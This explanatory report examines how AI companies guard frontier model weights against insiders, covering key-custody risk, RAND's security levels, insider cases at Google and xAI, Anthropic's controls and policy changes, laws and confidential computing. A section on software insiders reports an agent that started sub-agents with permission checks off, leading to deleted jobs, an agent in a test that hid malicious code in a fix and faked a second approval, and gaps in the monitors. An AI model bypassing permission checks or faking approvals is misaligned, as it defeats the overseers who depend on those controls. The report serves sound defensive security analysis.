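
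A company that serves customers from several data centres has a copy of the weights in each, so accidents are unlikely to destroy every copy. But if all the copies are encrypted with the same key, losing that key makes them all unreadable. Machines that already have the weights loaded can keep running, but they will need the key again after a restart. The company therefore has a strong reason to keep a spare key or allow emergency "breakglass" access.

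RAND is particularly worried about emergency access to encryption keys. Experts told its researchers that even in well-defended systems, a few people may have such access to all the keys. These people may work in operations, the legal department or law enforcement. RAND points out that some of these departments know little about technology, which makes them easier to attack.

For its highest security level, RAND proposes an irrecoverable key policy. If the holders lose the password or security key, there is no other way to retrieve a key or gain access, and "those data are lost forever". RAND also says staff at this level should never break the security rules to repair the system, even when it is down.

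The illustrative odds support RAND's argument. A 3-of-5 key has a 0.008% chance of leaking in a year and a 0.12% chance of being lost. Suppose the company adds a spare key held by one manager, who has the same 2% and 5% chances as everyone else. The chance of losing both keys falls to 0.006%, but the chance of a leak rises to about 2%, roughly 260 times what it was. Splitting the key among five holders then gives little protection, because a thief would go to the manager. If two managers each hold half of the spare key, the chance of a leak is 0.048%, still six times the original figure.

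The policy's cost would depend on how the company divides the main key. Suppose retraining the model would cost $200 million, about the reported figure for Gemini Ultra. The expected loss is then about $230,000 a year with a 3-of-5 split, but $19.5 million a year with a 2-of-2 split. These figures leave out the business lost while customers wait and the cost of a second round of safety tests. They also assume that one key protects every copy.

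RAND's wording seems to allow a threshold for the main key, as long as there is no other means of access. A company could also give each of two data centres its own 3-of-5 key with different holders. If one group lost its key, the other site could supply a new copy of the weights under the usual approvals. With independent holders, the chance of losing both keys in the same year is about one in 750,000. The chance of a leak doubles to 0.016%, because a thief can choose which group to recruit. This is still much lower than with either kind of spare key.

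The policy is harder to justify if holders might want to destroy the model or extort the company. Three of five holders can do this by deleting their shares or refusing to use them, and no authority can overrule them. That may be an acceptable risk for a model whose theft would be dangerous, because the company can retrain a model it has lost but has no way to undo a theft. The risk is not worth taking for an old model that the company has already released to the public, since a leak would do no further harm.

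## What have insiders taken from AI companies, and would divided custody have stopped them?

As of early December 2026, no employee or contractor is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a frontier model that its developer was keeping private. Two sets of weights did leak, but their developers had already sent copies to outsiders. In other cases, insiders took code or designs, or outsiders used a model without permission.

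Stolen weights, unauthorised access to a service, and stolen code or chip designs affect the owner very differently, though news reports often describe all of them as stolen AI. A thief who has the weights can run the model on his own machines for as long as he likes. Someone with unauthorised access to a company's service can use the model only until the company cuts him off. Code or chip designs don't let a thief run the model, though they may help him build a competing one.

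| Case | Whose access | What left the company |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2023 | Unknown, but Meta had sent copies to outside researchers | Weights |
| Mistral, 2024 | An employee of an early customer | Weights of an older model |
| Google, 2022–23 | Linwei Ding, a software engineer | Designs for chips, computers and software |
| xAI, 2025 | Xuechen Li, an engineer (alleged) | Confidential files, reportedly including code |
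| Anthropic, 2026 | A contractor | Use of a model, but not its weights |
| OpenAI, 2026 | An engineer (alleged) | Possibly recordings of meetings |

### Weights that the owner had already sent out

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the anonymous message board 4chan, and the leaker's name never became public. The largest model had 65 billion parameters, or about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, so anyone with a good home connection could download it.

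Every approved researcher received the complete weights, so Meta had in effect set up duplicate custody with many holders. If 1,000 recipients each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak would be 63%.

Split knowledge wouldn't have suited the researchers because they wanted to run the model on their own computers. A two-person rule would have needed someone in every laboratory to supervise copying, and Meta couldn't have enforced that. Meta could have kept the weights on its own machines and let the researchers run experiments there, though this would have restricted what they could do. Instead, in July 2023, it let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2.

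The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a Mistral model that was not available to download. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. He seemed fairly relaxed and suggested that the person who posted it credit Mistral.

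Mensch also said that the leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden pattern by which the owner can recognise its model. A watermark doesn't prevent copying, but if each customer's copy has a different one, the owner can tell which customer leaked the weights. That makes duplicate custody a little less risky, but only if the owner gets to see the leaked copy. A customer who quietly passed the weights to a foreign government would have much less reason to fear being identified.

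### Using a model without taking it

In April 2026, news outlets reported that unauthorised people had used Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company had made available only to selected organisations. They reportedly got in through a contractor's access. Anthropic said it was investigating.

Nobody in these reports copied the weights, so a two-person rule for copying them would have made no difference. Splitting the encryption key wouldn't have helped either, because the model was already running and answering questions. A second person could have reviewed the decision to give the contractor access, but would probably have approved it because the contractor had a legitimate need for access.

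As with the approvers' accounts discussed earlier, software can identify an account but not the person using it. Anthropic could reduce this risk by tying each account to a physical security key and watching for use from unexpected places.

### A year of uploads from Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account over almost a year, starting in May 2022. When the department announced the original charges in *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* (2024), prosecutors put the number at more than 500.

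The files described Google's AI chips, the computers built from them and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The categories of secrets that prosecutors listed did not include model weights. Meanwhile, Ding was negotiating to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, and he later founded another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

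Google's monitoring software missed the first year of uploads. In December 2023 it caught a later batch, which Ding uploaded from China. He told a Google investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted them. Trial evidence showed that he then downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer, less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December.

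According to The Wire China, Google found Ding's earlier uploads only because its security officials received a tip on 29 December about his activities in Beijing. They then searched his activity history, 19 months after the first upload. Ding had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and the FBI searched his home the day before.

Google already divided these secrets to some extent by limiting each category to employees whose jobs related to it. But Ding's job gave him access to information about both the hardware and the software of its data centres. Much of his work concerned GPUs, chips Google buys from another company, yet at least three of the seven categories of secrets he took concerned TPUs, which Google designs itself. A stricter division would probably have reduced what he could take. It might also have made his work harder, since an engineer who writes software for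 a data centre needs to know something about the machines in it.

A two-person rule for reading documents would not have worked, because engineers consult design files all day and their colleagues would soon have approved every request without looking. A two-person rule for sending files outside the company is more realistic, since engineers rarely need to do that. Ding would then have had to explain to a colleague why he was sending a chip design to his personal account. But Google would also have had to block unapproved transfers, and its software had failed to recognise Ding's uploads as confidential files. Blocking all uploads to personal accounts would be simpler and wouldn't depend on a colleague's judgement.

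While Ding was in China in December 2023, a colleague scanned his badge at the entrance to their building on three days so that he would appear to be at work. The colleague, who told Google that Ding had asked for this, may have known nothing about the theft and seen the request as a small favour. A thief who needs a second person's approval could also ask for it as a favour, which is a good reason not to let him choose his own approver.

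A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

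On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, fined him $2,500 and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Joya Williams had received eight years for selling Coca-Cola's documents. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

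### An engineer with access to everything

Xuechen Li apparently had even broader access than Ding. Li was one of the first 20 or so engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and helped to train its Grok models. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he had access to components across all of the company's technology. These are allegations, though xAI also says that Li admitted taking files in a handwritten statement and in meetings that his lawyer attended.

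According to xAI, Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025. That day he received $2.2 million for some of his shares, bringing his total from stock sales to about $7 million. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. On his last day he signed a certificate that he had returned everything. xAI discovered the copying on 11 August, 17 days after it happened, during a routine review of logs from its security software.

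xAI counts model weights among its trade secrets, but its description of what Li took is much vaguer: "cutting-edge AI technologies" with better features than ChatGPT's. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) describes the alleged theft as the company's "entire code base". Neither description establishes that he took weights.

It's hard to divide knowledge among 20 engineers who are building a whole system in a hurry. A company can narrow their access as it hires more people, although the early engineers may resent losing permissions that newer colleagues never had. A two-person rule for moving files off company laptops would have been less disruptive, and might have stopped Li if software had blocked any transfer that a second person hadn't approved. Software that only records transfers helps investigators only after the files have been taken.

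At a hearing in September 2025, Li's lawyer accepted that the court would issue a restraining order but worried that parts of it could force his client to incriminate himself. xAI then sued OpenAI too, naming a second former engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, and accusing OpenAI of encouraging recruits to steal source code, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025). Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 and again in June, this time without allowing xAI to amend it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she reasoned that asking a new employee about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft. Her ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct and didn't clear Li.

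### A recorder behind the television

The most recent case involves speech instead of files. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI concluded that somebody had installed it about two days earlier, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

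The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations in a meeting room. OpenAI fired him. He had no authority to attend meetings in the room, but security cameras had recorded him near it on several dates. Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, reports that the room had no camera when the recording device was placed there. Constantin (2026), in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*, reports the ticket, which recalls Ding's case. The charge is unproven, and OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

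Split knowledge offers little protection against a hidden recorder, because people who each know part of a plan put the parts together in meetings. A two-person rule for entering the room might have stopped whoever planted the device, but it would be awkward in an office. Locking the room between meetings and searching it regularly would be much easier.

A recording couldn't contain a model's weights, but it could contain training methods, product plans or the names of the people who approve access to the weights. The names would help an outsider who wanted to recruit one of those people, much as it would help to know who holds Coca-Cola's formula.

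### The cases nobody hears about

Six cases are too few to estimate how often insiders steal from AI companies, and the way they were discovered makes them unrepresentative. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because somebody posted the weights in public, which a spy would not do. Ding pitched his company to investors at a conference, and Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding still uploaded files for a year without Google noticing, so a more careful thief might never appear in a court record.

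Companies may also settle a case quietly. xAI says it held off suing Li while he seemed to be cooperating, and sued only after it found that he had withheld the password to an important account. If he had handed it over, the public might never have heard of the matter. Google had accepted Ding's statement that he had deleted his files, and might have taken no further action if nobody had sent the tip about Beijing.

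Even when a company knows what an employee took, it may not know what became of it. The law firm Beck Reed Riden, in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, asks how a company could show that a particular stolen file had shaped anything inside a competitor's model. A company can discover that a competitor has its customer list when the competitor starts calling the customers, but a training method that the competitor has absorbed into its own work is much harder to recognise.

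The lack of any known theft of closely guarded weights is therefore only mildly reassuring. Suppose five leading companies have each been a worthwhile target for four years, which makes 20 company-years without a known theft. If every theft became public, the risk could still be as high as about 14% per company per year, since a risk that high would leave a 5% chance of no thefts in 20 company-years. If only half of all thefts became public, the figure would be about 28%. The true risk may be far lower, but the public record is too short to establish that.

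We also can't tell from these cases how many thefts the companies' controls have prevented. Companies could publish how many requests for access to weights their approvers refuse, and how often the approvers catch fake requests sent by security teams as tests. These figures would be better evidence of whether a two-person rule works than a list of thefts.

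## How are frontier model weights guarded against insiders today?

Anthropic requires a second employee's approval before anyone gets access to the weights of its most capable models. But the company says its security isn't meant to stop a determined insider who works with those weights. RAND's 2024 study offers a standard for comparison by describing what a company would have to do to stop increasingly skilled attackers.

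### RAND's five levels

Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals looking for an easy target. Level 3 should stop organised criminals and insiders. Level 4 should stop the ordinary operations of the most capable hacking organisations, such as leading intelligence agencies, and level 5 should stop their top-priority operations.

The rules about people become strict at level 3:

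| Level | Who may reach the weights, and how |
|---|---|
| 3 | At most 100 people use the weights through tools that limit output, 50 work on them directly on an isolated network, and 20 can copy them. Several people, including a senior executive, approve each copy. Two people approve changes to sensitive code. |
| 4 | There is also a 24-hour delay for review, and no one or two people can enter without approval. |
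| 5 | Nobody works alone. |

The three limits at level 3 reflect what different jobs need. A researcher who only runs experiments can use a tool that returns a limited amount of data. An engineer who has to work directly on the weights can read them on an isolated network but can't send them outside it, and only the smallest group can make a copy.

The risk depends heavily on the size of that group. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each member has a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year. The chance that at least one of them tries is about 9.5% with 100 people and 2% with 20. A thief in the smaller group would still have to get the copy approved.

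The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how few people should have access. Members of a very small group have to handle every urgent repair and every request, and tired approvers read requests less carefully. The limits of 100, 50 and 20 people are matters of judgement, since nobody has measured how theft varies with the number of people who have access. Of the 32 experts, 14 worked at frontier AI companies and only two specialised in insider threats. RAND warns that a recommendation's inclusion in the study doesn't mean all the experts supported it.

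Because of the delay at level 4, people who weren't asked to approve a request have a day to notice it and object. The entry rule addresses a weakness of ordinary two-person rules, which fail if two colleagues conspire. Level 5 resembles the Air Force's no-lone zones for nuclear weapons, and every task takes up two people's time. A group called the SL5 Task Force has since published its own requirements for reaching this level.

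RAND's rules control who can reach the weights but don't divide the weights among several people, so an employee with approval to copy the model gets all of it. The rules are therefore a form of multi-party authorization rather than split knowledge, and they depend on the approvers refusing bad requests and on the company controlling where an approved copy can go.

### What Anthropic has in place

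Anthropic uses a stronger set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company introduced them in May 2025 with a new model, Claude Opus 4, and added more than 100 new security controls.

By then the October 2024 plan was in use. Employees get temporary access by giving a reason and getting a colleague's approval, and they also have to identify themselves with a physical security key.

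In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed the second approval as one of ten notable controls. The table groups all ten and compares how they affect two kinds of thief.

| Control | An outsider using a stolen account | An employee who already has approval |
|---|---|---|
| A second employee approves access | Has to fool a colleague | Has already passed |
| Physical security keys, approved devices, approved network locations and hourly logins (four controls) | Usually blocked | Passes every check |
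| Only approved software runs on employees' devices | Can't run most malware | Has fewer tools to choose from |
| Separate networks for systems of different sensitivity | Finds it harder to move between systems | Little effect on systems he may use |
| Weights can't go to storage outside the company's control | Blocked | Blocked, unless he can change the setting |
| Limits on outgoing data | Slowed down | Slowed down, unless he can reach the machines in person |
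| Central monitoring | May set off an alarm | May set off an alarm, though much of what he does looks normal |

Four of the ten controls check that the person logging in is the real employee, using a company device in an expected location. They protect well against the kind of attack that emptied Ronin, but they would not have stopped Linwei Ding, who was a real Google employee. The restrictions on storage and outgoing data matter more against someone like him because they apply even to employees the company trusts.

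Anthropic explains the second approval mainly as a defense against outsiders, saying that it makes the compromise of any one account less likely to expose the weights. The rule should also help against a dishonest engineer, but that depends on whether the colleague actually checks the request, as the hospital studies showed.

The company also applies a version of RAND's rule to sensitive code. Some changes to the repositories that contain weights and security systems need additional reviews, and particular teams are responsible for the most important parts. Anthropic uses its own model, Claude, to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. That seems reasonable for minor updates, but if an AI model replaced the second human for sensitive changes, the company would no longer meet RAND's requirement for two people.

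Outsiders can't tell how complete these protections are. In May 2025 Anthropic said it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. For public safety reasons, its February 2026 report leaves out part of the description of the second approval. According to a security blog post, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), by August the company had removed caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version of its next report, without saying which six.

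Keeping such details secret makes sense, because a list of exceptions would help a thief. But how much protection a two-person rule gives depends on its exceptions.

### What other developers have promised

METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the leading developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It reports that every developer in the comparison, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, commits to securing the weights of its more dangerous models against increasingly sophisticated thieves.

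The companies differ in how much they disclose about protection against insiders. OpenAI said in June 2024 that several people had to approve any grant of access to the storage holding its research models' weights. If the grant is permanent, this rule is weaker than Anthropic's, because an employee approved once can copy the weights on any later day. Google DeepMind based the security targets in its 2025 framework on RAND's levels. Meta promised in its 2025 framework to limit access to a small number of experts if a model turned out to be dangerous enough. xAI aimed in its 2025 framework to stop theft by a motivated attacker who isn't working for a state.

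Most of these are targets, which a company can meet in many ways. A promise of "level 3 security" is fairly specific, since RAND lists what the level involves. An employee or a regulator can check much less when a company promises to stop a motivated thief. Neither promise shows that the controls are in place.

### The insiders Anthropic left out

On 14 May 2025, shortly before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy. According to Anthropic's record of changes, the earlier version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people ASL-3 security had to stop. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, Anthropic's term for those who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights.

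An engineer who can request an hour's access to the weights might want to sell them to pay his debts. If no government has recruited him and he has no special skill at hacking, the new wording doesn't require Anthropic to protect against him, though the old wording did. The new wording still covers a company recruiter or accountant who tries to steal the weights, but she would first have to break into a system that the engineer uses every week.

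Anthropic called this a minor revision, and it did leave every control in place. The engineer still needs a colleague's approval, and the limits on outgoing data still apply to him. But the company no longer promises that these controls are good enough to stop him. Critics also objected to the timing, because Anthropic lowered the target just before it had to meet it.

The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the 2025 policy's reason for leaving out state attackers. Anthropic expected its tests to confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase the harm those attackers could do. A government with its own weapons programme may gain little from a chatbot's advice, but an engineer who steals the weights can sell them to a criminal group or post them online, giving the model to the people ASL-3 is supposed to keep away from it.

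In February 2026, Anthropic gave a different reason, writing that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". This is more convincing and more worrying. It means the company left these attackers out because it couldn't yet stop them, whatever harm they might do.

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic still excluded both groups in August and said that no frontier developer, itself included, could protect against them. This admission is stronger evidence about Anthropic than about the other companies, because Anthropic can't inspect their security and a company that falls short has some reason to say that everyone else does too.

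Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder. It is adding computers from several providers whose security varies, and AI models are improving faster than the defences around them. Each measure that stops people from misusing the model through the ordinary service also makes stolen weights more valuable, because a thief can run them without safeguards. An outsider who would once have paid for an account under a false name may now find it worthwhile to pay an employee to steal the weights.

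RAND's level 3 is supposed to stop insiders as well as organised criminals. Anthropic's similarly named ASL-3 has many of the same controls, but it is not meant to stop the insiders with the most direct route to the weights.

### Are a cloud provider's staff insiders?

Anthropic offers its models directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These cloud providers own the machines, and their technicians have physical access to the hardware. All three companies also develop their own AI models.

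*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on a discussion forum, argues that this arrangement probably breaks Anthropic's policy, in which Anthropic promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams. A team at Google, Microsoft or Amazon would surely count as one. The machines have to decrypt the weights, at least temporarily, to run the model, and critics say it is close to impossible to keep the weights from someone with unlimited physical access.

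Defenders of the policy reply that the May 2025 footnote covers this case. People who run the machines have access to systems that process weights, so they are sophisticated insiders and the promise doesn't apply to them.

The critics find this reading unnatural. They take an insider to be an employee or perhaps a contractor, and think it would be strange to call a rival company's chief executive an insider at Anthropic. They add that if the heads of Microsoft and Google DeepMind had authorised access, Anthropic would apparently not object to their taking the weights. The defenders answer that excluding someone from a security target doesn't give them permission to steal the weights.

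The defenders are right about that last point, and their definition has some support. CISA's list of insiders includes vendors, custodians and repair people, so a technician who replaces parts in an Amazon data centre fits it quite well. An executive at the same company fits less easily, because he probably has no access himself. But he could order or persuade the technician, whose access makes the theft possible, to help.

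If the defenders' reading is correct, however, the original promise is much weaker. Protection against corporate espionage would cover rivals that have to break in from outside, but not three large companies that already have the machines in their buildings. A reader of the policy could easily have assumed that it covered those companies too.

Anthropic relies on the cloud providers to control their own staff. It says partners must have equivalent security, including protection against insiders, code review by several people, audit logs and approval for access to deployed models. Providers also have a strong commercial reason not to steal from a customer, since other customers would leave. That reason is much weaker for a single technician offered a large bribe. The technical alternative is confidential computing, which encrypts data to hide it even from the people who run the machine. The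 next section looks at how well it works.

Anthropic is starting to face the same problem in its own data centres. In October 2026, as it prepared to run more of them, it added their physical security to its list of goals.

### From requirements to plans

Anthropic rewrote its whole Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, explains that the company had originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 2.2, from 2025, required security that could stop state attackers to be in place before a model could dramatically speed up AI research.

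The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for such a model. It also recommends that even a malicious employee with the highest level of access be unable to use the model to cause a catastrophe. But the company says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

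Its reason is that a careful company might fall behind while careless ones continue, which could leave the world less safe. This is a serious argument about pausing development, because most of the benefit of a pause goes to other people. It is less persuasive about insider security, because a company bears much of the loss if an employee steals its weights. But strict security slows research, and a company in a close race may decide to risk theft.

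The rewrite also dropped earlier policies' lists of required controls, which Anthropic now considers too rigid. Instead, the company describes its controls in a risk report every three to six months, and must then either keep to that description or report any noteworthy changes. Anthropic could therefore replace its two-person rule, as long as it said so and tried to avoid a significant increase in risk.

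This flexibility has advantages, because a required list can force a company to keep an outdated control, and a better design might one day make human approvals less important. But the company can also more easily relax a control that slows everyone down if no rule requires it.

The company publishes its plans separately, in a list of goals that Anthropic (2026) last updated on 19 October. It had not finished several measures that bear directly on insiders:

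| Measure | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| A second employee approves access to weights | In force |
| Limits on outgoing data | In force, though Anthropic called its first version preliminary |
| Central records of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour by insiders | Target of 1 January 2027 |
| Most of a long list of security improvements, some of them for data centres | Target of 1 July 2027 |
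| Models running in isolated environments | Planned for "the near future" |
| Level 4 security for models that could automate AI research | Recommended to the industry |
| Controls on every employee, including the chief executive, for the same models | Recommended to the industry |

In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, and postponed a study of them to work on more ordinary security improvements, but by October it had built a prototype. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) says that most of the work went into measuring how much the isolation would slow people down, and that the company did not focus on the physical security isolation would also require. RAND's level 3 already calls for an isolated network for people who work on the weights directly.

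Anthropic thinks its models could automate the work of large research teams as early as the beginning of 2027. It expects to have achieved most of its goals by then, but the deadline for the long list of security improvements is in July, and the company is aiming for "a strong majority" of them. The most valuable models may therefore arrive several months before the security meant to protect them.

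### When the insider is a piece of software

Anthropic's monitoring plans also cover AI agents, which it counts as insiders. An agent can make mistakes, follow bad instructions, or pursue a task in a way nobody intended.

The August risk report describes one such case, according to ai.rud.is. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off. One of them deleted many other jobs. The company's monitoring didn't cover that employee's use of AI, so the company learned what had happened only from the damage.

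Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. It says newer controls would very likely have stopped the agent from skipping the permission checks. Still, the case should worry anyone responsible for weights, because an agent that copied files instead of deleting them would have left no damage to notice.

The monitoring has other large gaps. Anthropic's automated monitors read all of some kinds of internal AI traffic, 0.2% of others, and even less of the rest. They pass about 50 cases a week to human reviewers, few enough for people to read properly. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks looking for ways around the system and found several, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

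AI agents could also defeat a rule that requires a set number of approvals. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested several models with internet access and without their usual safeguards. In one run, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It hid the code inside a genuine fix, then used a second account to make it look as if someone else had approved the change.

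The same trick would be harder inside Anthropic. Anyone can open an account on a public software site, but a request for weights requires a physical security key, which an agent can't press. The agent would have to persuade two employees to press theirs. This is a good reason to keep a physical step in the process, even when it annoys people, and to make sure that an employee can't leave his key plugged into a machine where it approves requests without him.

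Agents may also help with monitoring, the most tedious part of the defence. Thousands of employees and agents do more than any security team can review, but a model can review much of it and compare each access request with the employee's assigned work. A company that relies on this has to protect the monitoring model's instructions and records as carefully as the weights, because an insider who can edit them can conceal what they are doing.

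### What the law requires

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company. Developers choose their own measures, so a company may decide that a two-person rule is unnecessary. But if its framework includes one, the company can be fined for ignoring it.

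Anthropic keeps its framework for the California law separate from the voluntary policy discussed above, so a promise in the voluntary policy isn't automatically legally binding.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If an employee sold a model to a foreign company and nobody got hurt, the developer might have no duty under this part of the law to tell anyone. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for new legislation would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights, whether or not it caused harm (Anthropic, 2026). That would be a clear improvement, and it would make the public record of thefts more informative, since companies could no longer settle every case quietly.

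New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that it too requires large developers to publish frameworks, and that it gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Even in 72 hours, a thief with a fast connection could copy a large model about 20 times at the speeds discussed in the first section.

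The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security goes further than the American laws on insiders. A company that signs must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, and must include insiders among them. It must also check the backgrounds of staff who could get access to unreleased weights. A company with a policy like Anthropic's could argue that it meets the first requirement by protecting against employees who don't have access. A regulator might reasonably reply that the background checks show the code is mainly meant to address staff who could get access.

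All of these rules depend heavily on what companies say about themselves. Illinois goes further with SB 315, which Governor J. B. Pritzker signed in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could ask for the list of people who can copy the weights, pick some past approvals, and check whether the second person had read them. It took auditors with that kind of access to discover that the NSA's server racks were unlocked.

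## Can a model run without any person or machine holding all its weights?

A recipe can stay in a vault for years, but an AI company's machines have to read a model's weights for every word it writes. Some models use only part of their weights for each word, but that part changes from word to word, so all the weights have to stay available. To protect them from its own staff, the company needs a way to use the weights without letting anyone read them.

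### Why a model spread over many chips isn't a divided secret

Large models are already split across several chips because they don't fit on one. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives the usable memory of Nvidia's B200, a chip for AI data centres, as 183 gigabytes. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights would need at least nine of these chips, and nine would leave only about 87 gigabytes for customers' conversations.

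A model passes text through a series of layers, each with its own large tables of weights. Engineers divide a model among chips in two main ways. They can give each chip a block of consecutive layers, with each chip passing its results to the next. They can also divide the tables within a layer, so that each chip multiplies the same input by its own part of the table, and the chips combine their results before going on to the next layer. Companies often use both methods together.

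KFC's two spice suppliers are separate companies, and each has only half of the recipe. The chips that hold a model, by contrast, usually stand in the same racks and are run by the same administrators, so anyone who can read the memory of one can probably read the memory of all. Each chip also holds a piece of the actual weights, and a thief can simply put the pieces back in order. Splitting a model across nine chips therefore adds little protection.

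The company can protect the weights better by making the chips unreadable to the people who run them, or by giving the pieces to people who don't answer to the same boss.

### Encrypted weights and a program that nobody can change

Confidential computing makes the chips unreadable. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that the processors have keys fused into the hardware, and use them to encrypt whatever leaves the processor. They also isolate the protected program from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. In a typical arrangement:

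1. The company encrypts the weights and stores the file on an ordinary server.
2. A machine in the data centre loads the program that runs the model into a protected area. Its processor takes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The AI chip signs a similar statement about itself. Engineers call this attestation.
3. The company's key server checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs. If everything matches, it sends the decryption key to the protected area.
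4. The program decrypts the weights there and answers customers' questions.

An administrator with full control of the machine's operating system sees only encrypted data, and no employee needs to handle the key. But the approved program can read the weights, so the protection would fail if that program also wrote them to a disk. RAND therefore asks for protected areas that run only audited, signed code, and for code that can output only the model's answers. It also wants the key to be created inside the protected area and never stored anywhere else.

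The two-person rule then applies to each new version of the program, rather than to each engineer's access to the weights. This works better because colleagues have fewer requests to review and can spend a day on each. The company could also require three of five holders to sign the list of approved programs, using the joint signatures described earlier.

In 2024 RAND found the technology promising but not ready for commercial use on AI chips. Its experts disagreed about much else, but they overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Microsoft was working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring the technology to the machines that serve customers.

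Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found that machines with Nvidia's older H100 chips processed 4–8% less text with the protection on. Asad and Grunseid compared the same B200 machine with the protection on and off, and found a loss of 1–3% when the software was set up well. Most of the loss comes from encrypting what the chips send each other. It was about 1.5% for a model on four chips and about 3% on eight. With badly configured software, the loss was 30–40%, mainly because the software sent the chip many small commands and the protection made each one take longer.

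Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they have some reason to want good results, but they describe their method in enough detail for others to repeat it. They tested only the speed and assumed the security.

The protection also turns off some of the tools engineers use to find out why a model is slow, because those tools could leak data. Gekker and colleagues add that companies aren't sure how to investigate an incident inside a protected area they can't inspect, and that there is no common standard for checking attestations from different manufacturers.

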